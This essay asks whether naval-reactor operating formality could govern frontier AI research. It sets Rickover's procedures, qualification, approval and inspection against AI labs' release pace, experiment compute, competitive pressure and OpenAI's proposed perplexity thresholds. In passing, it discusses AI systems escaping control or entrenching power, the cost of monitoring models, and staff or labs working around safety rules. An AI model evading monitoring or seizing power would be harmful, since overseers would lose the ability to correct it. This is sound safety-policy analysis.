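# Whether nuclear-style operating formality can keep pace with AI research iteration

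## Naval operating formality and the two claims about AI research

Operating formality is a way of running a hazardous activity in which staff follow written procedures, only qualified people do the work, someone with authority approves each change in advance, the organisation keeps records, and independent inspectors check what it does. The US Navy has run its nuclear reactors this way since the 1950s. Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, work mostly by iteration: a researcher changes something, runs it, reads the result and changes it again, usually with many experiments running at once. For several years, writers on AI safety have asked whether the laboratories should adopt methods like the Navy's, and whether research could continue if they did.

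### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, is responsible for every reactor that drives an American warship. It began in August 1948, when the Navy created a nuclear power branch under Captain Hyman Rickover. Rickover, later an admiral, ran the program for more than 33 years. The program belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Its director, Admiral William Houston, is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile.

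The program's authority comes from Executive Order 12344 of February 1982, which Congress has since written into law. Its unusually broad mandate covers the research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and final disposal of naval reactor plants, as well as radiological safety and choosing, training and assigning the people who run the plants (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

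The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* of April 2026 gives the newest official count, 96 reactor plants. At the end of 2024 the program counted 97 reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). At 96 or 97 a year, the total should now be near 7,800. Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, reports over 179 million miles steamed with no reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed human health or the environment. Williams heads the nuclear security agency, served on submarines and was writing a tribute, so the claim warrants some caution. It is consistent with the program's own dose figures in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), which show that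 total exposure in 2025 was about 2 per cent of the 1966 peak, with 17 per cent more nuclear-powered ships in operation.

This record covers reactors, not ships. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968. A separate certification program, SUBSAFE, covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface after flooding.

Naval Reactors has no rival supplier. One contractor runs its laboratories, another buys its major components, and two private shipyards build all its ships. The Department of Energy's budget document refers to "the naval nuclear core vendor" in the singular. Defense Daily's *BWXT Wins $1.4 billion In Naval Nuclear Propulsion Contracts* reports that roughly $1.3 billion of the $1.4 billion went to BWX Technologies for long-lead material in fiscal 2026. This is not a formal statement that the company has no competitor,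 but the Navy plainly cannot take its order elsewhere if a reactor comes late. The program's competitive pressure comes from foreign fleets. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that the program "must outpace adversaries". A frontier AI laboratory, by contrast, competes for the same customers as several other companies, all of which release new models often.

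### The parts of operating formality

Rickover reluctantly wrote an article on management in 1979, though he doubted that anyone could teach the subject in an article. Yang reprinted it in 2025 in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. Formality is one of the nine rules, and Rickover used the word narrowly to mean putting communications and actions in writing. The wider practice of operating formality has five parts.

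Work begins with a written procedure. Mueller and colleagues describe radiological work in which trained staff follow "engineered technical work documents", a supervisor directly controls the job, and separate radiological staff oversee it. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026) note in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* that crews at the program's land-based prototype reactor in New York State use procedures nearly identical to those on warships.

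Nobody stands watch without qualifying first. Trainees spend 24 weeks in the classroom at Nuclear Power School and another 24 at a working reactor, either ashore or on a moored training ship, where they must qualify as operators before going to sea. They must qualify again on the ship they join, and lectures and casualty drills continue for as long as they are posted there. Rickover wanted operators to know why a step was right as well as what the step was, so the course includes thermodynamics and reactor physics. The director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates in person.

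Changes need approval in advance. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, headquarters makes all major technical decisions on design, procurement, operation, maintenance and training, and headquarters engineers set the specifications for everything else. The program qualifies new instruments and control systems before installing them on a ship, and it runs promising new designs on the prototype first. It deliberately separates the crews who operate the plants from the people who improve them, and designs its reactors to run without scientists or engineers on board.

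Written records let later engineers find out why earlier ones did something. Rickover called this invaluable because people take what they remember with them when they leave. He also warned that without a written record, nobody can be sure that others have understood an instruction or carried it out.

The remaining part is independent inspection, which Rickover considered necessary because even the most dedicated person makes mistakes and many people are less than fully dedicated. Headquarters keeps its own representatives at the laboratories, prototypes, shipyards and main contractors, and the Department of Energy lists independent oversight and formal auditing among the costs it pays for. The inspectors are independent of the crew or contractor doing the work, but not of Naval Reactors, which writes and enforces the standards and also wants the ships at sea. This complicates using the program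 as a model of outside regulation.

Rickover made named individuals responsible for all of this, because he thought shared responsibility meant that no one was responsible. Key staff across the program reported to him directly and regularly, in plain English, on what had gone wrong, what they were doing about it and what help they needed.

Heating up a reactor is a routine operation that involves most of these parts. Water circulates through the core in a closed system and expands as it warms to operating temperature. The surplus passes through a bed of ion exchange resin, which purifies it, and then into holding tanks. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, explain that standard Navy instructions set the procedures for handling radioactive liquid and the limits on releasing it. The operators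 on watch have qualified on a live plant. The program totals the releases from its ships and bases, and reports that the long-lived gamma radioactivity discharged within 12 miles of shore has stayed below 0.002 curie in every year since 1971. A Department of Energy laboratory checks harbour samples at least once a year. Sailors have no room to improvise in any of this, and they don't need to, because heated water behaves the same way every time.

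### The graded approach

An organisation that applied the full set of rules to every task would get little done. Under a graded approach, managers match the strictness of the rules to the hazard of each activity. Naval Reactors says that risk measures should be "commensurate with the risks involved", and that the program is "failure intolerant where necessary" but accepts calculated risks where practical.

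Radiological controls are graded by risk. Staff take air samples when a job could release radioactive particles into the air, and the work documents require containments and further controls as the risk of inhalation grows. Some rules are absolute, such as the ban on entering the reactor compartment until the reactor has shut down. For training, the program sometimes removes the hazard, so it doesn't have to choose between strict and lax rules. Mueller and colleagues describe mock-ups of propulsion spaces that simulate steam, heat and machinery without high voltage or high pressure, so trainees can make mistakes in an emergency response without hurting anyone.

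Grading can also lag behind the facts. From 1960 the program limited each worker's dose to 3 rem per quarter (the rem is a unit of radiation dose), and from 1967 to 5 rem per year as well. The national advisory council on radiation protection stopped recommending a quarterly limit in 1987, but Naval Reactors kept its limit until 2022. No one in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, so the quarterly limit cannot have constrained anyone's work for four decades. Keeping it probably took little effort, but it is a small example of how slowly a careful organisation drops a rule, even one with an exact limit and complete data on whether it mattered.

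The example also shows that grading depends on some way to rank hazards before the work starts. AI research has no agreed hazard unit comparable to the rem or curie for radiation, so a laboratory that wanted to grade its experiments would have to rank them by judgement, based on what the model can do, what tools and network access it has, and who could get hold of it.

### Two claims

The dispute over whether AI laboratories can adopt naval operating formality involves two main claims. Claim A is that this formality would cripple AI research, and it rests on four premises.

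1. **A1.** AI research needs many quick cycles of trial and correction.
2. **A2.** Formality lengthens each cycle, because people must write procedures, wait for approvals and complete records.
3. **A3.** Formal procedures presuppose a settled technology, whose normal behaviour people know well enough to write down.
4. **A4.** Rivals will not wait for a laboratory that slows down.

Claim B is that formality needs to cover only a few high-consequence operations, which are activities whose failure could cause severe or irreversible harm outside the team doing them. This claim also has four premises.

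1. **B1.** Few operations in AI research can cause severe harm.
2. **B2.** People can identify those operations in advance.
3. **B3.** They make up a small share of the work.
4. **B4.** The rest of the work stays free of the rules.

Claims A and B conflict less than they appear to. Someone could accept every premise of Claim A for a laboratory that put all its experiments under naval rules and still accept Claim B, under which formality lengthens fewer cycles. If one experiment in a thousand needs a second signature, the average researcher will hardly notice.

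But this reply does not address A3, the need for a settled technology. The few dangerous operations may well be the newest ones, where nobody yet knows what a good procedure would contain. Even if these operations are a small share of the work, they can delay the rest, as when a hundred people cannot proceed until one large training run is approved.

B2 matters more than B1, because knowing that only one experiment in a hundred is dangerous is of little use to a laboratory that cannot tell which one. Which experiments are dangerous may also change as models gain abilities, so that a test that was ordinary with last year's model becomes hazardous with this year's. B4 requires somebody to defend the free zone against new rules, since rules tend to accumulate after each mishap and, as the quarterly dose limit suggests, to stay in place.

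A1 is also open to challenge, because running more cycles is only one way for a research field to get the information it needs. Engineers who build things that must work the first time run fewer tests but learn more from each, by designing it to produce large amounts of data and comparing the data with detailed predictions. This requires a model good enough to make those predictions, so on this point A1 depends on A3. If AI researchers cannot foresee what a change will do, they have little choice but to try it and see.

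### What Raemon and Byrnes have argued

Two writers on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, have treated the comparison at length, though neither defends Claim A or Claim B in quite the form above. Raemon's *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022) goes through some of the research on high-reliability organisations, which hardly ever fail despite working in complex fields where failure is catastrophic. The original studies covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear aircraft carrier. Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) replies in part to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had described the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices as one of the dumbest mistakes a group of smart people had ever made. Byrnes had spent about six years as a physicist at a firm where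 colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, though he did not work on those projects himself.

Raemon's main doubt concerns feedback. Power plants, carriers and hospitals repeat roughly the same task with the same goal, and mistakes tend to cause accidents soon. AI research is less repetitive, and its mistakes may take longer to show. Raemon suggested that a closer parallel would be research on dangerous biological agents or the design of new aircraft for the carrier, since those aircraft mostly work too. Raemon says the post reflects about ten hours of reading and reaches no strong conclusion. Still, its distinction between repeating an operation and inventing one is sound and supports A3. The Navy divides labour along this line, with crews following procedures on plants that other people developed.

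High reliability is also not quite the same as operating formality. In *Managing the Unexpected*, the management book Raemon drew on, Weick and Sutcliffe warn that plans can blind people to events that do not fit them, and recommend that decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. Naval Reactors centralises its major decisions, though in a headquarters staffed with technical experts. Raemon thought several of the book's habits would transfer to AI companies, among them tracking failures, auditing current practice and refusing to oversimplify. Deferring to experts seemed harder to transfer, because the person who knows most about designing AI may not think much about security. A laboratory could adopt the easier habits without requiring prior approval for experiments, with a much smaller burden than Claim A supposes, but it would forgo much of the protection that a naval engineer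 would expect.

Byrnes gives the sharpest version of A3. In his outline of high-reliability engineering, engineers first establish exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will meet. They then model everything from the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole device, and compare those models with simulations and laboratory tests. They trust the device only after realistic full-scale trials whose measurements match the predictions. They also assemble and inspect it carefully and analyze near misses. Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with top human ability, given the task of founding and running an innovative company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody gave Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because no such business existed. An AI doing comparable work would pursue tasks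 no one can now describe, at a speed no human could follow, and its value would lie in doing what nobody had specified. Byrnes concludes that, in one sense, the engineers' methods obviously do not apply.

The argument is strong against trying to specify an AI's every action, but it bears less directly on operating formality, which governs what the staff do. Without knowing what a model will be like, a laboratory can write down who may start a training run, which network connections must be closed first and who has authority to stop the run. Writing procedures for recognising problems is harder. A reactor operator recognises an abnormal reading because the manual gives the normal range. A laboratory can tell staff to halt when something looks wrong with a new kind of model, but it cannot define "wrong" as exactly, and halting at every surprise would interrupt a great deal of research.

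Byrnes also answers yes. The solar probe's instrument had passed many tests on the ground, but its first exposure to the sun's corona was the real mission, with no second attempt. He argues that there will likewise be no second attempt when very capable AI systems first have the chance to spread, invent new technologies and entrench their own power. He regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum needed to make such a task very difficult rather than hopeless, but he does not know how to apply them to AI. A workable specification would presumably concern an AI's motives or disposition more than its particular actions, and he thinks the field is nowhere near having one. He also thinks existing AI companies seem to lack the capability, the culture, the time and generally even the desire to do such engineering. If he is right about the stakes, Claim A could be entirely true and still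 be no argument against formality, because survival would require accepting the crippled research.

The rest of the exchange bears mostly on Claim B. A natural objection to Byrnes is that people need to specify only what an AI must not do, not everything it should do. Byrnes replies that no one can engineer "don't break the law" to the required standard either, because a clever system that follows prohibitions to the letter will find gaps in any list of them, and one that reliably follows their spirit hardly needs more than one. A commenter on the post pointed to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from unwanted outcomes and work back to the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, engineers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent. This approach is close to Claim B. It suits cases where hazardous conditions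 are visible from outside, such as a model under test having a live internet connection, but is weaker where the danger lies in what the model has learned.

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can run unlimited low-stakes tests and correct their mistakes as they go. Byrnes answers with an old worry about nuclear weapons. If a bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere, testing one at a tenth of that yield, then one at two tenths, and so on, does not help, because each success shows only that the limit is higher. When a reader proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, Byrnes compared the plan to certifying a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour and then driving it fast through cold rain. This is a problem for B2, because a laboratory that sorts its experiments by what earlier models did may classify the first dangerous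 one as harmless. How much this matters depends on whether abilities arrive with warning signs that a careful team could recognise. Byrnes says that his argument holds whether progress is gradual or sudden, because in either case the world in which the systems finally act will differ greatly from any safe test. That is plausible for the autonomous systems he has in mind, but less so for next month's version of a familiar model.

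Raemon returned to the subject in March 2023, shifting the focus from technique to organisation. Some laboratories planned to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Raemon argued that this plan works only if the people in charge ask before every step whether the next system is safe to run, and treat an indefinite pause as a real possibility. Several ordinary problems make this difficult. Careful work is annoying, and employees who do not believe in the danger will work around the rules. The signs that it is time to stop are subtle. Idle teams press their managers for work, and researchers who disagree with a pause can leave and continue elsewhere. The last point extends A4 to inside the company, because a laboratory's rivals can hire the people it has asked to wait.

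Two of Raemon's comparisons in that piece deserve weight. An acquaintance of Raemon's with experience of biological laboratories said their leaders generally try to get work classed in the lowest safety category they can argue for. If AI companies behave the same way, B2 faces a problem of incentives as well as knowledge, because the people best placed to identify a dangerous operation are the ones the label would slow down. The other comparison is with an American hospital group that took about eight years to reduce its rate of serious safety events. Raemon inferred that an AI company might need to start changing its culture long before it had anything dangerous to run. The evidence is thin, as Raemon later conceded, calling the hospital's graph probably exaggerated and confused but still treating it as a hint of the minimum time such a change could take.

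A2 concerns how much speed is lost to reliability, and the discussion offers experience on this but no measurements. A commenter on Byrnes's post who had long worked on large cloud systems, none of them safety-critical, wrote that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability each further improvement takes far more money and time than the one before. Teams leave out features too complicated to prove correct, every addition takes longer than expected, and staff must investigate anomalies that turn out to be harmless. The commenter doubted that competitors would accept such a slowdown. But if the burden rises steeply only at high reliability, the early improvements should be fairly easy, and a laboratory that has not yet made them could become more reliable before its expense and delays began to resemble the Navy's.

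## How fast frontier laboratories iterate, and what competition adds

Any rule that makes people wait has to fit the pace of the work it applies to. Frontier laboratories release a model every month or two, while their researchers finish experiments every day. Outsiders can measure how often models are released fairly well, but they can hardly measure the pace of experiments.

### Releases in 2026

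According to its developer notes, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, followed by four versions of Flash, its cheaper and faster line, on 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. The gaps between these releases shrank from 89 days to 63, then 23, then 20. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google called its most capable model, came out on 13 October, and three more Gemini 4 models had joined it by 18 November, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Including the smaller Flash-Lite models, Google released eleven general-purpose models in 272 days, or about one every four weeks. The pace is much slower if only the top models are counted, since almost eight months separate 3.1 Pro from Argon.

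Anthropic releases models at a similar pace. Tech Jacks Solutions counted seven models in about six and a half months, ending with Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026), and Anthropic launched Opus 5 on 24 July. Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Epoch AI's newsletter dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November. Successive versions of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, were therefore 84 and 69 days apart.

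At OpenAI, the recent gap between model announcements is about two months. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described Astra as upcoming. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, the day before Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

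A company can release a model every month even if each takes longer than a month to develop, because its teams develop several in parallel. If prior approval requires a three-week safety review and the company has enough reviewers to run several at once, each model comes out three weeks later, but the company releases just as many in a year. If a single board reviews models one at a time, the company can release at most 17 a year, not far above Google's present rate.

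Rapid replacement also limits how long a qualification on a particular model is useful. On 8 October, 56 days after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google stopped letting customers select it and began routing their requests to 3.8 Flash automatically. Someone who had qualified on 3.7 Flash, as a naval operator qualifies on a reactor, could have used that qualification for only eight weeks. A laboratory could instead write its procedures for a type of operation, such as giving network access to a model under test. Those procedures would outlast any one model, provided the next model behaves much like the last in the respects they cover.

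### Experiments and final training runs

Most of a laboratory's iteration happens between releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that the final training runs that produce released models took a small share of research and development computing at all three. OpenAI was spending about ten times as much on computing as either of the others. According to Epoch, frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because they face many plausible research directions and have to find out which ones work. This is good support for premise A1, that AI research needs many quick cycles of trial and correction.

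Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers 2024 and combines press reports of the company's total spending with Epoch's own calculations of what the released models cost to train. Those calculations leave out the "derisking" runs that prepare for a final run. The experiments' share of spending also overstates their share of computation, because final runs use the chips more fully. Still, these errors would have to be very large to reverse the result.

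Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024 and projected $9 billion for 2025. For 2026, it reports a commitment of about $50 billion for all computing, including serving customers, roughly triple the 2025 total. Even at the 2025 rate, research computing costs about $25 million a day, so a complete halt could waste something like that much daily. Waiting for approvals would waste less, because another experiment can use the chips in the meantime. The researcher loses time, but the company need not lose much computing.

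Epoch's figures show that final runs use a small share of computing, so a laboratory could put every final run under strict rules and leave most of its research computing untouched. The figures do not show that those rules would cover everything hazardous, because Epoch did not measure danger. Its category of research computing includes preparatory runs, and some of those may involve models as capable as any on sale. OpenAI's safety staff were already worried about Astra before its release.

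### Five kinds of work

Formality would affect each kind of work differently. The table gives the available figures. Durations marked "probably" are rough guesses based on ordinary practice in the field, because the companies do not publish them.

| Kind of work | How many | How long each takes |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | No public count | Probably hours to days |
| Evaluations | Many tests for each major model; no public count | No public figure |
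| Large reinforcement learning runs | No public count | Probably weeks |
| Internal use | Continuous | Can begin well before release |
| Public releases | About one every four or five weeks at Google and Anthropic | Ten to twelve weeks between versions of Anthropic's Fable |

A two-week review would be tolerable for a release or a large training run but absurd for an experiment that finishes overnight. The right amount of review is less clear for evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, because they are part of the safety work and delaying them delays information that a reviewer needs. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had therefore built automated evaluations to keep up, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon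 covers risks ranging from biological weapons and hacking to manipulation and loss of control. Requiring a new procedure for every test across such a range would probably lead to less testing.

Internal use has no natural stopping point. Once staff have a new model, they use it all day, largely to write code. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, with human developers reviewing it. According to PulseAugur's summary, *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*, AI's share of Anthropic's merged code had passed 80 per cent by May 2026, and the company's engineers' quarterly output had risen eightfold. These figures may overstate the gain in progress, since studies of programmers elsewhere have found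 that finished software grew far less than the volume of code.

However, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, states that AI had not significantly accelerated research and development from end to end, and that humans remained involved even as AI took over some components. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

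This figure weakens premise A2, that formality lengthens each cycle. If a person already handles nearly nine changes in ten, the work already pauses where someone could check it against a rule and leave a record. Replacing the present check with a stricter one might add only minutes for most small changes. But a developer who steers an AI assistant towards a working program isn't providing the independent approval that the Navy's system requires from someone with authority over the person doing the work.

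The figure may not hold for long. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. His interview, published on 29 November, seems to conflict with the safety report of six weeks earlier. But it also covered three newer models, and the head of a laboratory has reasons to describe its methods as powerful, so the safety report deserves more weight on what had happened by October. Like that report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a modest role for automation. He wrote in November that his company's models had improved faster in 2026 mainly because of long-running research and more computing power, with automation contributing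 a smaller part. He expected AI to produce fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, as Su Yang (2026) relates in *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again"). If he is right, any procedure that needs a human decision will take up a growing share of each cycle, even if the procedure never gets longer.

### A rival's standards

Many of the laboratories' own staff think that commercial competition, which Naval Reactors does not face, keeps the laboratories from being careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a consensus that progress might soon require a slowdown but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow development.

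In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would rather be careful together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. This is a serious argument against relying on one laboratory's restraint. It does not show that careful work is impossible, because the dilemma arises only if both players could be careful and would prefer that to both racing.

Some evidence suggests that competition leads developers to take less time than they otherwise would. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, judging from outside the company, thinks a larger run would have needed more time, which OpenAI probably declined to take because of market pressure. If a company will cut short work that would have improved its product, a safety review with no visible benefit to customers is probably also at risk of being shortened or skipped.

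In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the process it uses for models that could cause severe harm, to account for competitive pressure. The framework is a kind of graded approach, in which a model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before deployment and one with Critical capability must also have them during development. The update says OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

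This reasoning holds only for some dangers. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, refusing the same request adds little protection. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for OpenAI to lose control of a model on its own computers. The clause is therefore easier to defend for public release than for training or internal use, and its wording refers to a rival's release. Even with the four conditions, the clause lets the least careful competitor influence everyone else's rules. Frontier Voices' *Competition* reports that Anthropic also loosened its commitments, dropping the core pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, though rivalry may not have been the only reason.

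### Shared thresholds

By late 2026 OpenAI was asking for rules that would also bind its rivals. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made the case on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, published jointly with the company. They credited competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, but they also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

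Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. They gave the example of OpenAI's September pause in training and testing, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost", though they gave no figure.

AI safety lacks a common unit like the rem, and the proposal is also an attempt to supply one. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. In the logarithmic form that the company publishes, the score measures how improbable the model rated each token (a word or piece of a word) on average, so lower is better. Su gives Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 since GPT-6. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but cannot say what they will be.

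Comparing laboratories by perplexity is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose two models have the same total surprise on a passage, 100 units. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports 1.0 per token, and one that divides it into 125 reports 0.8. That gap is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it comes entirely from how the companies split the words. Measuring surprise per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. Unlike the rem, perplexity measures ability rather than harm. A laboratory could use it to decide when to examine a model more closely, but not to decide which of two experiments with the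 same model needs the stricter rules.

Constantin also notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. According to Su, some critics suspect that OpenAI wants common limits in order to gain time for itself. That is possible, but OpenAI also gave up some secrecy to make the proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

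### How much time a lead allows

An agreement among the leading American companies would still leave out developers close behind them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led with 368.

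The three-month figure depends partly on the date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights became public on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Other major open releases since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a typical lag of about four months. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead could be longer. Even so, if the closed laboratories all halted, they might have only a few months before an open model that nobody can withdraw matched their best commercial model.

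Whether one company could adopt formality alone without losing its lead depends on what the rules delay. If a laboratory leads by 93 days and adds a two-week review before each public release, while its researchers carry on working, its lead in released models drops to 79 days and stays there, because every model is late by the same amount. If the laboratory instead applies formality to all its experiments and its research runs 10 per cent slower than its rival's, it loses about 36 days of its lead each year, and the lead is gone in roughly two and a half years. If its research runs 25 per cent slower, the lead lasts one year.

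Some controls fall between these cases. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' work took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work itself, The Rundown AI reported. The monitoring doesn't make anyone wait, but on a fixed budget it leaves about 17 per cent less computing power for the monitored work. The effect on the whole research effort would be smaller, because training and other unmonitored work would not need the extra computing power.

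Premise A4, that rivals will not wait, is a strong objection to one company slowing all its research alone, but a much weaker objection to a fixed delay before release. OpenAI had already interrupted some training in August, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), and still announced Astra in early September. Even a fixed delay reduces the money available for the next round of research, because late products bring in less revenue. The delay would do more harm if the review kept a new model from the company's own researchers and AI had begun to speed up their work substantially. Each generation would then start later and with weaker tools, so the delay would grow from one model to the next. Google's October finding suggests that this effect was still small there, so reviews before internal use would slow research less now than they may in a year or two.

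## The naval program's own speed and limits

The Navy's first nuclear submarine does not fit well with Claim A, which treats naval formality as slow and suited only to settled technology. When the Navy formally asked for a nuclear propulsion plant in August 1949, nobody had built a reactor that produced useful amounts of power. USS *Nautilus* went to sea with such a reactor in January 1955. In 1948, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had expected nuclear-powered combat ships to take fifteen years.

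### Building the prototype and the submarine together

*Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) describes how a more cautious program would have developed a submarine reactor. A contractor would first build a test reactor with its parts spread out so that engineers could observe and change each one. Once that worked, the contractor would build and test a plant able to drive a vessel. The system might be ready for a combat submarine after perhaps fifteen years of operation.

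Rickover merged the two test stages by having his contractors build a full-size reactor and steam plant, known as Mark I, inside a section of submarine hull at a government test station in the Idaho desert. He also had the Electric Boat shipyard in Connecticut start on *Nautilus* before Mark I had run. The Navy's ship designers wanted four months of experience with the prototype before they began the contract design, which would have put completion in September 1956 at the earliest. When pressed, they offered June 1955. Rickover insisted on 1 January 1955, a date he had set himself.

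| Date | Idaho prototype | *Nautilus* |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Construction begins | Navy wins authority to build |
| June 1952 | Workers install the reactor vessel | Keel laid |
| March 1953 | First chain reaction | Hull under construction |
| June 1953 | 100-hour power run | Hull under construction |
| January 1954 | In use for tests and training | Launch |
| December 1954 | In use for tests and training | First chain reaction |
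| January 1955 | In use for tests and training | First voyage |

The August 1950 schedule had construction of the prototype ending in December 1951, but its first chain reaction came fifteen months later. Under the designers' original plan, each month of that delay would have delayed the submarine by a month. Because work on the two overlapped, *Nautilus* left the dock only 16 days after Rickover's target date. Rickover accepted the risk of wasting a hull, betting that no law of nature ruled out a small, powerful reactor that sailors could run.

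### What stayed fixed and what changed

Rickover was rigid about the prototype's layout because a pipe that fit in Idaho also had to fit in Connecticut. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, he once ordered a coffee maker removed from the prototype hull. He was just as strict about cleanliness. Manufacturers had to follow special wrapping and tagging rules, and one officer in Idaho was personally responsible for the cleanliness of every component in the plant.

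Much else in the design stayed open to change. Rickover's slogan was "Mark I equals Mark II", meaning that the prototype should match the plant in *Nautilus*, but when tests exposed a weakness, engineers sometimes corrected it only in the submarine. In September 1950, design changes were arriving faster than the shipyard's small staff could handle them. The shipyard also built a full-size wood and cardboard model of every pipe, valve and large motor, in which parts could be moved cheaply. Rickover climbed through it looking for valve handles that would stick out into a walkway. The admiral in charge of shipbuilding did not forbid further changes to *Nautilus* until late 1952, when the keel had been laid and the schedule was slipping, and he still allowed changes that safe operation required.

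This qualifies premise A1, that research needs many quick cycles. The naval engineers also went through many cycles, but they did most of them in cheap materials and became stricter as mistakes became more expensive to undo.

The rules for operating the plant were much less developed at this stage. During the first start-up in Idaho, automatic safety circuits shut the reactor down repeatedly, usually because the instruments were too sensitive. Over the next two months the team removed three quarters of those circuits. They then raised the power in steps of 5 per cent and analysed the plant's condition after each one. So the early program loosened a safety rule within weeks when the evidence allowed.

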